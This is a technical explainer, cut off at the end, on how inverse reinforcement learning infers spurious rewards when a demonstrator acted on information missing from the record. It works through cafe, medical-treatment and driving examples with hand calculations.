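# Worked examples of inverse reinforcement learning mistaking information-driven behaviour for preference

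## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes the demonstrator knew

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wants from a record of what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Most later work follows *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights. Google has used it to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

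Inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong when the demonstrator acted on different information from what is in the record. She may have acted on something only she could see, or to find something out. A method that doesn't account for this will treat the action as something she liked doing, and so infer a reward that does not exist.

### The parts of the problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually set in a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts, illustrated here with a woman looking for coffee. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where she is, what time it is and whether the cafe is open. An action is something she can do, such as walking to the cafe. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what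 happened before s. The reward R(s,a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a starting state is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

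An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

IRL takes the reward out of this list. The learner, which is the algorithm, receives the remaining parts and a record of the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour the data describe. The record is a series of pairs (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁) and so on, and the s in each pair is the recorded state. The learner then looks for the reward that best explains the actions. In the Bayesian version it starts from a prior P(R) over rewards and computes

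P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀|s₀,R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × …

Each factor is the probability of one action under the policy that R implies. A hard-optimal model gives zero probability to any suboptimal action. A soft-optimal model makes better actions more probable than worse ones, so an occasional suboptimal one does not rule out a reward.

### Acting on a belief

People seldom see the whole state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent sees only the observations. Its belief is the probabilities it assigns to the facts it cannot see, and it updates them by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

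When the demonstrator's beliefs are part of the model, an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to the woman if it is open and 0 if it is shut, and a kiosk in the other direction, which is always open, is worth 4. She has time for one trip and thinks the cafe has a 0.6 chance of being open. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should choose it over the kiosk. Now suppose she can phone the cafe first. With probability 0.6 she learns that it is open and collects 10, and with probability 0.4 she learns that it is shut and goes to the kiosk for 4. Her expected reward rises to 6 + 1.6 = 7.6. The increase of 1.6 is the call's value of information, which is the amount an observation adds to the expected reward of later decisions, before subtracting any penalty for making it. She should phone if the nuisance of calling takes 1 off her reward, but not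 if it takes off 2.

The value of the call depends on how likely she thinks the cafe is to be open, and it would be zero if she were already certain either way. Suppose a neighbour walks past with a takeaway cup before she picks up the phone, and she would expect this half the time when the cafe is open and one time in ten when it is shut. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the cafe is open rises from 0.6 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04), or about 0.88. The call is now worth about 0.47, less than it costs, so she sets off without phoning, although neither her tastes nor the cafe has changed.

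### Where the assumption enters

Each factor in the Bayesian formula has the form P(a|s,R), where s is the recorded state, so the formula assumes that the demonstrator acted on exactly that state. Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL implies the same assumption, because the demonstrator follows a policy that maps states to actions and the learner has trajectories that are "perfectly observed". IRL with this assumption is called fully observed IRL. For the woman with the phone, the correct factor would be P(a|b,R), where b is her belief.

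In the phone call example, suppose the data include whether the cafe was open, as they would if someone had merged them with opening hours. A fully observed learner then assumes the caller knew this too, in which case phoning lowers her reward by 1 and gains her nothing. If the learner keeps that penalty and assumes she is hard-optimal, it can explain the call only by adding a bonus of at least 1 for phoning. This bonus is a spurious reward, because she has no such preference for phoning.

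The assumption does little harm in some tasks. In an essay in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of people picking their favourite photos from a display, where they can see everything that matters to the choice. They argue that in most real tasks, people have limited information, which changes over time.

Methods that allow for a demonstrator with partial information have existed for years. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, observed that most algorithms of the time modelled the environment as an MDP, and they presented algorithms for the partially observable case. The basic approach is to replace states with beliefs about the state. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) treats a demonstration as the sequence of the expert's observations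 and actions, and infers from it the probability of each state at each step. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the usual algorithms can then run on an MDP whose states are these beliefs.

This has two drawbacks, which help explain why fully observed IRL has stayed in use. First, an ordinary log holds states and actions but not what the demonstrator perceived, so someone has to record that separately or guess it. Second, the computation is heavy. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, call it "often unrealistic" to assume that the agent has full information, but they describe the alternative's inner step, finding the best policy in a POMDP for a given reward, as computationally intractable.

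### When the demonstrator knows more than the record

The demonstrator may know more or less than the recorded state shows, and Steinhardt and Evans describe both cases. If an agent has more information than the learner's model allows, a sensible plan can look irrational. If the agent has less, the learner may conclude that it does not value something it merely failed to get. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, likewise distinguish between demonstrations that the learner only partly observes and experts who only partly observe the state.

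*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the demonstrators knew something the dataset omits. Patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, do best on Treatment A, and patients with high blood pressure do best on Treatment B. Doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Conventional IRL may then conclude that Treatment B has the higher reward and that 25 per cent of the doctors are acting suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with excellent doctors and a missing variable. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and they choose to trust the doctors.

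A driver who brakes for a hazard she can see, but which is missing from the data, is in the same position as the doctors. The omission is sometimes detectable, because she brakes on some days and not on others in what looks like the same state. Benac and colleagues point out that no policy defined on the recorded state alone can match both choices. But if the hazard is there on every recorded drive, she brakes every time and the record is consistent.

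Economists deliberately build a version of this mismatch into their models. In dynamic discrete choice, the econometric method that Rawat and Rust set beside IRL, the agent sees the state and also a private shock to the appeal of each action. The analyst cannot see the shocks, so a person who always takes her best action looks partly random. This allows for only a narrow kind of hidden information, because in the standard model the shocks average zero in every recorded state and, given the state, today's shock does not help predict tomorrow's. Children crossing outside a school violate both assumptions. They make braking better at that spot on average, and a child in the road at one moment is usually still there at the next. The part of the hidden information that does not average out ends up in the estimated reward.

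### When the demonstrator knows less than the record

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels from home to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner assumes that the person had full knowledge, and so knew the cafe was closed, it will infer some other preference, such as a liking for walks, rather than a wish for a drink there.

In the earlier example, the woman with a belief of 0.6 and no phone walks to the cafe, finds it shut and gets 0. In the learner's data the cafe was shut from the start, so she appears to have turned down 4 at the kiosk for nothing. A hard-optimal learner can explain her choice by inferring that the walk is worth at least 4 to her, or that she does not care for coffee. Both inferences are false. She made no mistake, because the cafe was the better bet given what she knew.

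They also imagine a program that infers a person's goals from the keys she presses on her laptop. She keeps forgetting her passwords and having to reset them, so IRL might infer that resetting passwords is one of her goals. A log of her key presses would contain each password from the last time she typed it, so the learner would already have the information she lacks. The same mismatch arises when a traveller detours to read a sign whose text is already in the map data, or when a worker checks a fact that is already in the log before acting on it.

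Steinhardt and Evans point out a complication in the password case. They attribute the resets to forgetting, which they say a POMDP-style model captures poorly because people forget some strings of characters and not others. An ideal Bayesian agent that had once known the password would still know it. Replacing states with beliefs would therefore fix the cafe example more readily than the password example, which also needs a model of memory.

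In another of their cases, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may wrongly believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. The recorded action is the same in all three cases, so what can be inferred about her wishes can depend heavily on her hidden beliefs. If she believed the drug works, taking it suggests that she wants to get better, but if she picked up the wrong pill, it reveals almost nothing about what she wants.

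### Why a wrong reward travels further than a wrong copy

A designer who only wants to reproduce behaviour can skip inferring a reward and fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, a method called behavioural cloning. A policy cloned from the woman who walked to the closed cafe would repeat her mistake by walking there at the times she did, but the error would be limited to those trips.

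The argument for IRL, which Arora and Doshi credit to Stuart Russell, is that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it still applies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can, in principle, transfer to new ones. But a spurious reward transfers too. If the learner has credited walking with 4 points, a planner that maximises the learned reward will choose walks in any town, including ones where every cafe is open, and will include as many as the rest of the reward allows. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same kind of failure using the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that mistakes the work for the preference will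 predict more boring work even after a short cut to the goal appears.

Rewards learned by IRL can transfer poorly to new environments even when the demonstrator saw everything. This is because many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car with a reward learned from city traffic may do well in the city but fail on country roads if the learner has not separated the drivers' preferences from the way city traffic moves. More varied data can help. Villin and colleagues cite results in which demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics resolve the ambiguity.

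Steinhardt and Evans say that such identification problems are related to mis-specification but distinct from it, and the closed cafe example supports this. If the only problem is ambiguity, the true reward is among the candidates and more data can single it out. In the cafe example, the true reward is 10 for the open cafe, 4 for the kiosk and nothing for walking. Under that reward, walking to a cafe known to be closed is a mistake, so a hard-optimal learner rejects the true reward. Data from a second town with its own closed cafe would lead the learner to reject it again for the same reason.

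## How to trace an example through a fully observed learner

It is easy to see in words that a fully observed learner will misread the walk to the closed cafe. It is harder to say how large the spurious reward will be, which action or place it will attach to, and whether it will change a later plan. Answering those questions takes numbers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the demonstrator's true problem, including what she can see, and solve it.
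2. List what the record keeps.
3. Work out how often each action occurs in each recorded state.
4. Fit a reward to those frequencies.
5. Compare the fitted reward with the true one.
6. Give the fitted reward to a planner in a different setting.

The treatment example is small enough to take through all six because each doctor makes only one decision per patient. A van driver's round trip will illustrate what a single decision cannot.

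### The true problem and the record

Benac and colleagues attach no rewards to the treatments in their example, so we can assign a reward of 1 to the right treatment and 0 to the wrong one. A doctor who can see the blood pressure then gives Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low pressure and Treatment B to everyone else.

Assuming the doctors make no mistakes ensures that any oddity in the learned reward comes from the missing information. But a perfect demonstrator may take the same action every time in some recorded state. A soft-optimal learner then has no finite solution, because raising the reward for that action always improves the fit. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to distinguish the effects of her mistakes from those of her private information.

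The record keeps the treatment and omits the blood pressure, so every patient is in the same recorded state. In general, if x is the recorded state and z is a fact that only the demonstrator knew, the frequency of action a in the record is

π(a|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) π(a|x,z)

where P(z|x) is the share of visits to x on which z was true. Here A has a frequency of 0.25 and B has 0.75. The weights are shares of visits and not of people. If the patients with low blood pressure all came back for a second appointment and got A again, they would account for 0.5 of every 1.25 visits, and the frequency of A would rise to 0.4. The learner would then fit a different reward to doctors whose preferences had not changed.

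It is simplest to use these exact frequencies, as if the record were endless. Sampling noise then plays no part in the result.

### Fitting with the hard-optimal model

The hard-optimal model turns each recorded action into a set of inequalities. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. In the simplest version, the reward R depends only on the state, and the actions are relabelled so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is a₁. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The value of her policy satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when a₁ leads to at least as much value as any alternative from every state, or P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition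 from the Bellman equation, the rule that a state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Substituting for V gives

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

When rewards attach to actions, as they do in the treatment example, the equivalent condition is

R(x,a₁) + γE[V(x′)|x,a₁] ≥ R(x,a) + γE[V(x′)|x,a].

In the treatment record, A and B both occur in the same recorded state. The learner infers that each treatment is at least as good as the other, so their rewards must be equal. It concludes that the doctors are indifferent between the treatments, although each doctor had a definite preference for every patient.

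Many rewards can satisfy the inequalities. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell favoured those that make the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. These criteria affect the size of a spurious reward. In the phone call example, the bonus of 1 is only a minimum, and selecting for a wide margin may give a larger one. When tracing an example by hand, it is safer to report the bound.

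### Fitting with the soft-optimal model

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the main soft-optimal method, maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it models a demonstrator who maximises her reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. At temperature 1, the model consists of three equations:

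Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + γE[V(x′)|x,a]

V(x) = ln Σ_a exp Q(x,a)

π(a|x) = exp(Q(x,a) − V(x))

Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing under the model. V is a softened maximum of the Q values, and it makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the last equation gives the one that does most of the work in a hand calculation:

ln π(a|x) = r(x,a) + γE[V(x′)|x,a] − V(x)

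No further decision follows a treatment, so the term in V(x′) is zero, and V(x) is the same for both treatments. Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B leaves

r(B) − r(A) = ln 0.75 − ln 0.25 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The learner therefore finds B better than A by 1.10 for every patient, including the quarter for whom it is the wrong treatment.

The learner would still return 1.10 if the right treatment were worth 100 instead of 1, because the doctors would make the same choices. If the doctors are soft-optimal, the learned number does depend on the treatment's value, but it distorts that value. For example, if the right treatment is worth 3 more than the wrong one, a soft-optimal doctor who sees the blood pressure chooses correctly about 95 per cent of the time. This gives A an overall frequency of 0.27 and B a learned advantage of 0.98. The true advantage of B is 3 for patients with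 high pressure and −3 for those with low pressure, or 1.5 on average. The learned advantage matches none of these, and it cannot exceed ln 3 (about 1.10) however much the right treatment is worth.

In larger problems, the learner has to search for the reward. Gleave and Toyer describe a loop that solves the three equations for a trial reward, compares the resulting behaviour with the record, and adjusts the reward to make the recorded actions more likely. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance or time, the adjustment for each weight is the demonstrator's average total of that feature minus the model's. The search stops when the two totals match.

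An older and simpler method, maximum entropy IRL, gives each possible path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this matches the causal version when outcomes are certain, but implies risk-seeking when they are random. Suppose a safe route is worth 0, and a short cut is worth 2 half the time and −10 the other half. The simple extension of the older method to random outcomes weights the three possible paths by 1, 0.5e² and 0.5e⁻¹⁰, so it predicts that the traveller will take the short cut and succeed 79 per cent of the time. The causal version uses the short cut's expected reward of −4 and predicts that she will try it less than 2 per cent of the time. An example that involves chance therefore needs the causal version, or the learner's error about chance will be mixed with its error about information.

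The causal version does not solve the information problem. Gleave and Toyer say that causal entropy conditions only on information available to the agent at each step, meaning the current state and what came before it. The learner therefore doesn't assume that the demonstrator foresaw the future, but it still assumes that she knew the whole recorded state and nothing else.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

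With no restrictions on the reward, the soft-optimal model can fit almost any behaviour exactly. If a policy π gives every action some probability and the reward is r(x,a) = ln π(a|x), then V = 0 in every state solves the model's equations. The first equation gives Q(x,a) = ln π(a|x), the second gives V(x) = ln Σ_a π(a|x) = ln 1 = 0, and the third returns the original policy. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and note that it fits observed behaviour perfectly.

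The argument applies regardless of whether the demonstrator saw less than the record shows, saw more, or chose at random. In the treatment example, it gives A a reward of ln 0.25 = −1.39 and B a reward of ln 0.75 = −0.29, which are again 1.10 apart. The resulting policy matches the recorded frequencies exactly, giving A to a random quarter of patients and B to the others. It chooses the right treatment only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas the doctors were always right.

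Matching the frequencies is also different from predicting individual choices. Benac and colleagues describe maximum entropy IRL as minimising the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. In the treatment example, no reward can bring the average of this quantity below 0.56 per patient, although it could approach zero if the record included blood pressure. Their own method starts from this kind of misfit.

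A good fit means more when the reward has few adjustable parts. A learner that can use only distance and time may be unable to reproduce a detour, and its failure would show that something is missing. However, a permitted feature may happen to coincide with the hidden reason for the detour, and the learner would then attribute the detour to that feature. Using a separate reward for each state and action helps in tracing an example because it shows everything the frequencies can support, but the perfect fit is then no evidence that the learned reward is correct.

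### Which rewards to hold fixed

The learner also needs some rewards to be fixed in advance. With |S| recorded states and |A| actions in each, there are |S| × |A| rewards to find, but the action frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. A common remedy is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still make wrong predictions for new settings.

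In the treatment example the anchor makes no difference. Setting A at 0 puts B at 1.10, and setting A at 5 puts B at 6.10. When one decision leads to another, a wrong anchor can move reward from one action to another. Suppose a van driver at a depot finishes her shift with probability 0.8 and drives to a yard with probability 0.2. At the yard, she finishes with probability 0.5 and drives back to the depot with probability 0.5. There is no discounting, and the value after finishing is 0. Fix the reward for finishing at the depot at 0, and try two anchors for finishing at the yard:

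| Fitted reward | Finishing at the yard fixed at 0 | Finishing at the yard fixed at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to yard | −2.08 | −0.08 |
| Yard to depot | −0.22 | −2.22 |
| Round trip | −2.30 | −2.30 |

Both columns reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly. In the first, she dislikes driving to the yard, and in the second, she dislikes driving back.

The best rewards to hold fixed are those with independent evidence, such as fuel costs or time. In the phone call example, the spurious bonus appeared only because the learner kept the known penalty for calling. If the penalty had been free to change, the learner could have set the total reward for phoning at 0, and nothing in its output would have looked strange. Fixing known penalties makes a spurious reward visible, but if one of them is wrong, the error will show up as a reward somewhere else.

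### The round-trip equation

The round-trip total in the table stayed the same because the unknown values cancel. Suppose a path starts at x₀, passes through x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns to x₀ after n steps. If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, each step satisfies

r(x_t,a_t) = ln π(a_t|x_t) + V(x_t) − V(x_{t+1})

Adding the steps cancels the value of every intermediate state. The path ends where it began, so V(x₀) cancels as well, leaving the round-trip equation:

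r(x₀,a₀) + … + r(x_{n−1},a_{n−1}) = ln π(a₀|x₀) + … + ln π(a_{n−1}|x_{n−1})

Gleave and Toyer use the same kind of cancellation to find the probability of a whole path in a deterministic problem. For the van driver, the log probabilities sum to ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.1, or −2.30. The total can never be positive, because the logarithm of a probability never is.

Now suppose each leg costs 1.5 in fuel. The round trip costs 3, but the fitted rewards for it total only −2.30, so the learner must add a bonus of 0.70. If the driver went to the yard because of something the record omits, that bonus is spurious. The equation determines the total bonus but not whether it belongs to the yard, the drive out or the drive back.

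Potential shaping explains why the total is safer to compare than the separate legs. Shaping assigns each state a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to x′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other added reward may change it unless one knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states. Someone who walks over a hill and back to her starting point gains no height, and shaping likewise gives no net benefit around a loop.

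*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that shaping adds γ^TΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) over a path of T steps, which depends only on the path's ends and its length. Without discounting, this is zero for a closed loop. In the van example, changing the yard's anchor from 0 to −2 lowered the yard's value by 2, which made the drive out look better by 2 and the drive back look worse by 2.

The equation fails with discounting, because the sum of discounted rewards around the loop then equals the sum of discounted log-probabilities plus (1 − γⁿ)V(x₀). If γ is 0.95, the loop has two steps and V(x₀) is 10, the extra term is 0.975, which could easily be larger than the effect of interest. One way to avoid this term is to compare two deterministic paths with the same start, end and length. The unknown values are the same for both paths, so the difference in their discounted rewards equals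 the difference in their discounted log-probabilities.

Random outcomes also prevent the cancellation, because the soft-optimal equation contains the average value of the possible next states and the path includes only one of them. A fixed deadline prevents it too, because being at the depot with an hour left has a different value from being there with a minute left. The simplest case to trace by hand is a deterministic problem that ends when the demonstrator reaches a particular state.

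The inferred reward also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the van's round-trip total doubles to −4.61. With the fuel cost fixed at 3, the learner would now infer a penalty of 1.61 instead of a bonus of 0.70. Anyone who fixes some rewards in real units therefore has to justify the temperature as well. Benac and colleagues keep theirs at 0.3 whenever they compare the size of their method's adjustments, because the temperature changes the scale.

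### Comparing the rewards and planning with them

Comparing learned and true rewards entry by entry can be misleading, because shaping can change individual rewards without changing what the demonstrator should do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other using only shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average. A sensible comparison uses quantities that shaping doesn't change, such as the total reward for a round trip or the difference in reward between two actions with the same result.

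The true reward in the treatment example depends on blood pressure, which the learner's states do not contain. It can be compared with the learner's reward by averaging it over the patients in the recorded state. With 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.75, a difference of 0.5. The learner's difference of 1.10 is more than twice that. If soft-optimal doctors could not see blood pressure either, as the learner assumes, they would choose B 62 per cent of the time, and the learner would recover the correct difference of 0.5.

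The last step is to apply the learned reward in a hospital where 60 per cent of patients have low blood pressure. A planner that maximises the reward gives B to everyone and is right for 40 per cent of them. Giving everyone A would be right for 60 per cent, and the original doctors would still be right every time. A planner that keeps the soft-optimal randomness gives A to a quarter of patients and is right 45 per cent of the time. Because the choice of planner changes the size of the failure, an example should state which one it uses. Maximising the reward shows most clearly which treatment the reward favours, while the soft planner gives the learner's prediction of what the demonstrator would do.

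### What robustness would require

Skalse and Abate give a general definition of when a wrong model of the demonstrator is harmless. Let f be the learner's model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, and let g be how she actually does it. If her true reward is R*, the learner sees g(R*) and looks for a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). The definition also needs a standard for when two rewards are equivalent. Skalse and Abate use two: the rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, they rank all policies alike.

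For the model f to be robust to the difference between f and g, the rewards R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). The definition also requires that f differs from g, that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that f allows every behaviour g can produce, so that the learner never receives data its model rules out. Skalse and Abate say that most sensible algorithms could do without this last condition when the only problem is an action that the demonstrator never takes.

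Their definition uses the same states for the learned reward and the true one, so applying it to the doctors again means averaging over blood pressure. With the original rewards, B is the best single treatment for everyone, and the learner also prefers it. The learned reward therefore passes the weaker test in the original hospital, even though its size is wrong. Now suppose that giving A to a patient with low pressure is worth 10 and the other rewards stay the same. The doctors behave exactly as before, so the learner still prefers B, but A is now the best single treatment because it averages 2.5 and B averages 0.75. The two true rewards produce the same record but have different best treatments, so no learner can be right about both without further information.

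Skalse and Abate generalise this. They prove that the hard-optimal model is not robust to any misspecification. Like the soft-optimal model used here, Boltzmann rationality makes choice probabilities proportional to the exponential of value, but it assumes that the agent will act optimally afterwards. The two models are the same for a single decision. Boltzmann rationality recovers the correct optimal policies from any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. When tracing an example, one should therefore check whether the most frequent action in each recorded state would also be the best one for somebody who knew exactly that state. Here, the most frequent action is the best one with the original stakes, but not when treating low pressure is worth 10.

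A stricter result holds for the maximum causal entropy model. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model is robust only to a wrong temperature. This is consistent with the van example, where doubling the temperature turned a bonus into a penalty, because a change of scale can preserve the ranking of policies while changing the split between known fuel costs and an unexplained bonus.

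They also show that almost no natural model of behaviour is robust to a wrong transition function or discount factor. This matters for hidden information because a doctor who sees the blood pressure knows which treatment will work for her patient, while the transition probabilities in a dataset without that reading describe the average patient. Their standard for robustness is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal policies, and they expect a small error in the transitions to lead to similar policies.

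Skalse and Abate add that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies after the transitions or the discount factor change, even if the model of the demonstrator was correct. A failure in a new setting is therefore not enough to show that hidden information caused it. The comparison with doctors who cannot see blood pressure helps to check whether it did. If a reward learned from a demonstrator who knew exactly the recorded state fails in the same way, ordinary ambiguity is enough to explain the failure.

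## Braking for a hazard the learner cannot see

In the treatment example, every patient was in the same recorded state, so the learner could only assign the spurious reward to a treatment. A driver passes through many recorded states, and if the hazard she brakes for appears more often in some places than in others, the learner will misjudge the reward in those places.

Suppose a driver regularly passes a delivery van parked at the kerb. On 20 per cent of passes, a pedestrian steps out from behind it. The driver sees the pedestrian in time to brake, but the record holds only the car's position, the parked van and whether she braked. Driving on is worth 1 to her when the road is clear and −100 when somebody is in it. Braking is worth 0. Either way, she then continues along the same road, so her choice has no later consequences. Her best policy is to brake when she sees a pedestrian and drive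 on otherwise, which gives an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 per pass.

Driving on is also worth 1 on the rest of the road, but she touches the brake there 2 per cent of the time out of habit. This occasional braking gives the soft-optimal learner a finite solution.

### The penalty on parked vans

The learner has two recorded states to fit, "beside the van" and "elsewhere". Driving on and braking lead to the same next state, so, as with the two treatments, their rewards differ by the difference between the logarithms of their frequencies. Fix the reward for braking at 0 in both states, which is its true value. The reward for driving on is then

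- beside the van: ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39
- elsewhere: ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.89

The gap is ln 49 − ln 4, or about 2.51. The driver values an empty road beside a van exactly as much as an empty road anywhere else, and she would not slow down if she could see behind the van. Yet anyone reading the fitted reward would conclude that she dislikes passing parked vans, strongly enough to cancel nearly two thirds of the appeal of driving on. Potential shaping cannot explain the gap either, because each comparison is between two actions with the same start and the same end.

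The size of the penalty depends only on how often she brakes, both when passing vans and on the open road. If pedestrians stepped out on 5 per cent of passes, the penalty would be 0.95, and if they stepped out on half of them, it would be 3.89. If she braked on the open road 1 per cent of the time instead of 2, the penalty on vans would be 3.21, although nothing about the vans would have changed. As in the treatment example, the size of the stakes does not affect the penalty.

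Vans hide pedestrians, and how much a van is worth avoiding depends on whether the driver sees those pedestrians in time. A driver who does loses the 1 point for driving on in one pass out of five, so passing a van lowers her average result by 0.2. A car that cannot see pedestrians and drives on regardless averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2 beside the van, which is 20.2 worse than on the open road. The fitted penalty is about twelve times too large for the driver and eight times too small for the car, so it does not work as learned caution for either.

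A hard-optimal learner does not infer this penalty. Both actions occur in both places, so it infers that the driver, like the doctors, is indifferent between them, and it assigns driving on a reward of 0 everywhere. If the designer first reduces the record to the most common action in each state, the driver never brakes in the data the learner receives. The learner then infers only that driving on is at least as good as braking, with or without a van.

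Data cleaning can bring the penalty back, though. Suppose the designer discards any action with a frequency below 5 per cent as probable noise. Both actions remain in the data beside the van, but only driving on remains elsewhere. Driving on is now worth exactly 0 beside the van and anything from 0 upwards on the open road, and a learner that favours wide margins will push the open-road figure up. The designer's settings then determine the size of the resulting aversion to vans.

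### Planning with the fitted reward

A planner that added up the raw rewards would drive in circles, because every cell of open road has a reward of 3.89. Suppose instead that the designer keeps only the penalty of 2.51 for passing a van and adds a penalty of 1 for each extra cell of road, to cover time and fuel. If the direct street has one parked van on it, the planner will take a detour of two extra cells to avoid it, but not three. It will do so even when the van is empty, the pavement is deserted and the whole street is in plain view. The driver in the record would not have gone even one cell out of her way, since her own penalty for passing the van is only 0.2.

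How far the planner drives depends on two assumptions, the temperature and which reward the designer holds fixed. At a temperature of 0.3, the same record gives a penalty of 0.75 and no detour, while at 2 it gives a penalty of 5.01 and a detour of up to five cells. If the designer had instead fixed driving on at 1 in both places, the learner would have put braking at −0.39 beside the van and −2.89 elsewhere, and the 2.51 would appear as a preference for braking near vans. A planner that maximises this version of the reward drives on in both places and collects 1 in each, so it has no reason to go round. Braking is in fact worth 0 in both places, so the version that produces the detour holds the correct reward fixed.

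If there is no way round, driving on has a fitted reward of 1.39 and braking has 0. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the higher fitted reward, therefore never brakes, even when a pedestrian is behind the van. Yet the same reward makes the car take detours to avoid empty vans when it can.

A planner that samples from the soft-optimal policy brakes on 20 per cent of passes, as the driver did, but at random. It drives on with probability 0.8 whether or not anyone is there, so its average return is 0.8 × −19.2 = −15.36.

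| Policy beside the van | Brakes when a pedestrian steps out | Passes on which it hits someone | True return per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | always | 0% | 0.8 |
| Braking every time | always | 0% | 0 |
| Sampling the learned policy | 20% of the time | 16% | −15.36 |
| Greedy planning | never | 20% | −19.2 |

Counting how often the sampled policy brakes would not reveal a problem. A policy cloned directly from the record would earn the same return without taking the detour.

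A car that cannot see the pedestrian does best by braking every time, and the learner would have inferred this if the driver had been equally blind. A soft-optimal driver who could not see behind the van would value driving on at its average of −19.2 and would almost never do it, and a fully observed learner would recover that value from her record. The learner goes wrong because the real driver drives on only when the road is clear, so in her record driving on never hurts anybody and always earns a reward of 1, even though it would average −19.2 for a car that cannot tell when the road is clear. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) builds its account on this difference between seeing and doing, and uses hard braking as one of its examples.

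The fitted reward has no term for pedestrians, so better sensors alone would not fix this. A planner that detects a pedestrian would still compare 1.39 with 0 and drive on. Someone has to add the pedestrian to the record and fit the reward again.

### Refitting with the pedestrian in the record

Once the record shows pedestrians, "beside the van" splits into two recorded states. The driver always drives on in one and always brakes in the other, so a soft-optimal learner has no finite solution for either. To get finite values, suppose that she makes the wrong choice on 2 per cent of passes in each state. In the original problem, where the record omits pedestrians, this assumption raises the penalty on vans only slightly, from 2.51 to 2.58.

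With pedestrians in the record, the fit is:

- elsewhere: driving on is worth ln 49 ≈ 3.89
- beside the van, clear: ln 49 ≈ 3.89
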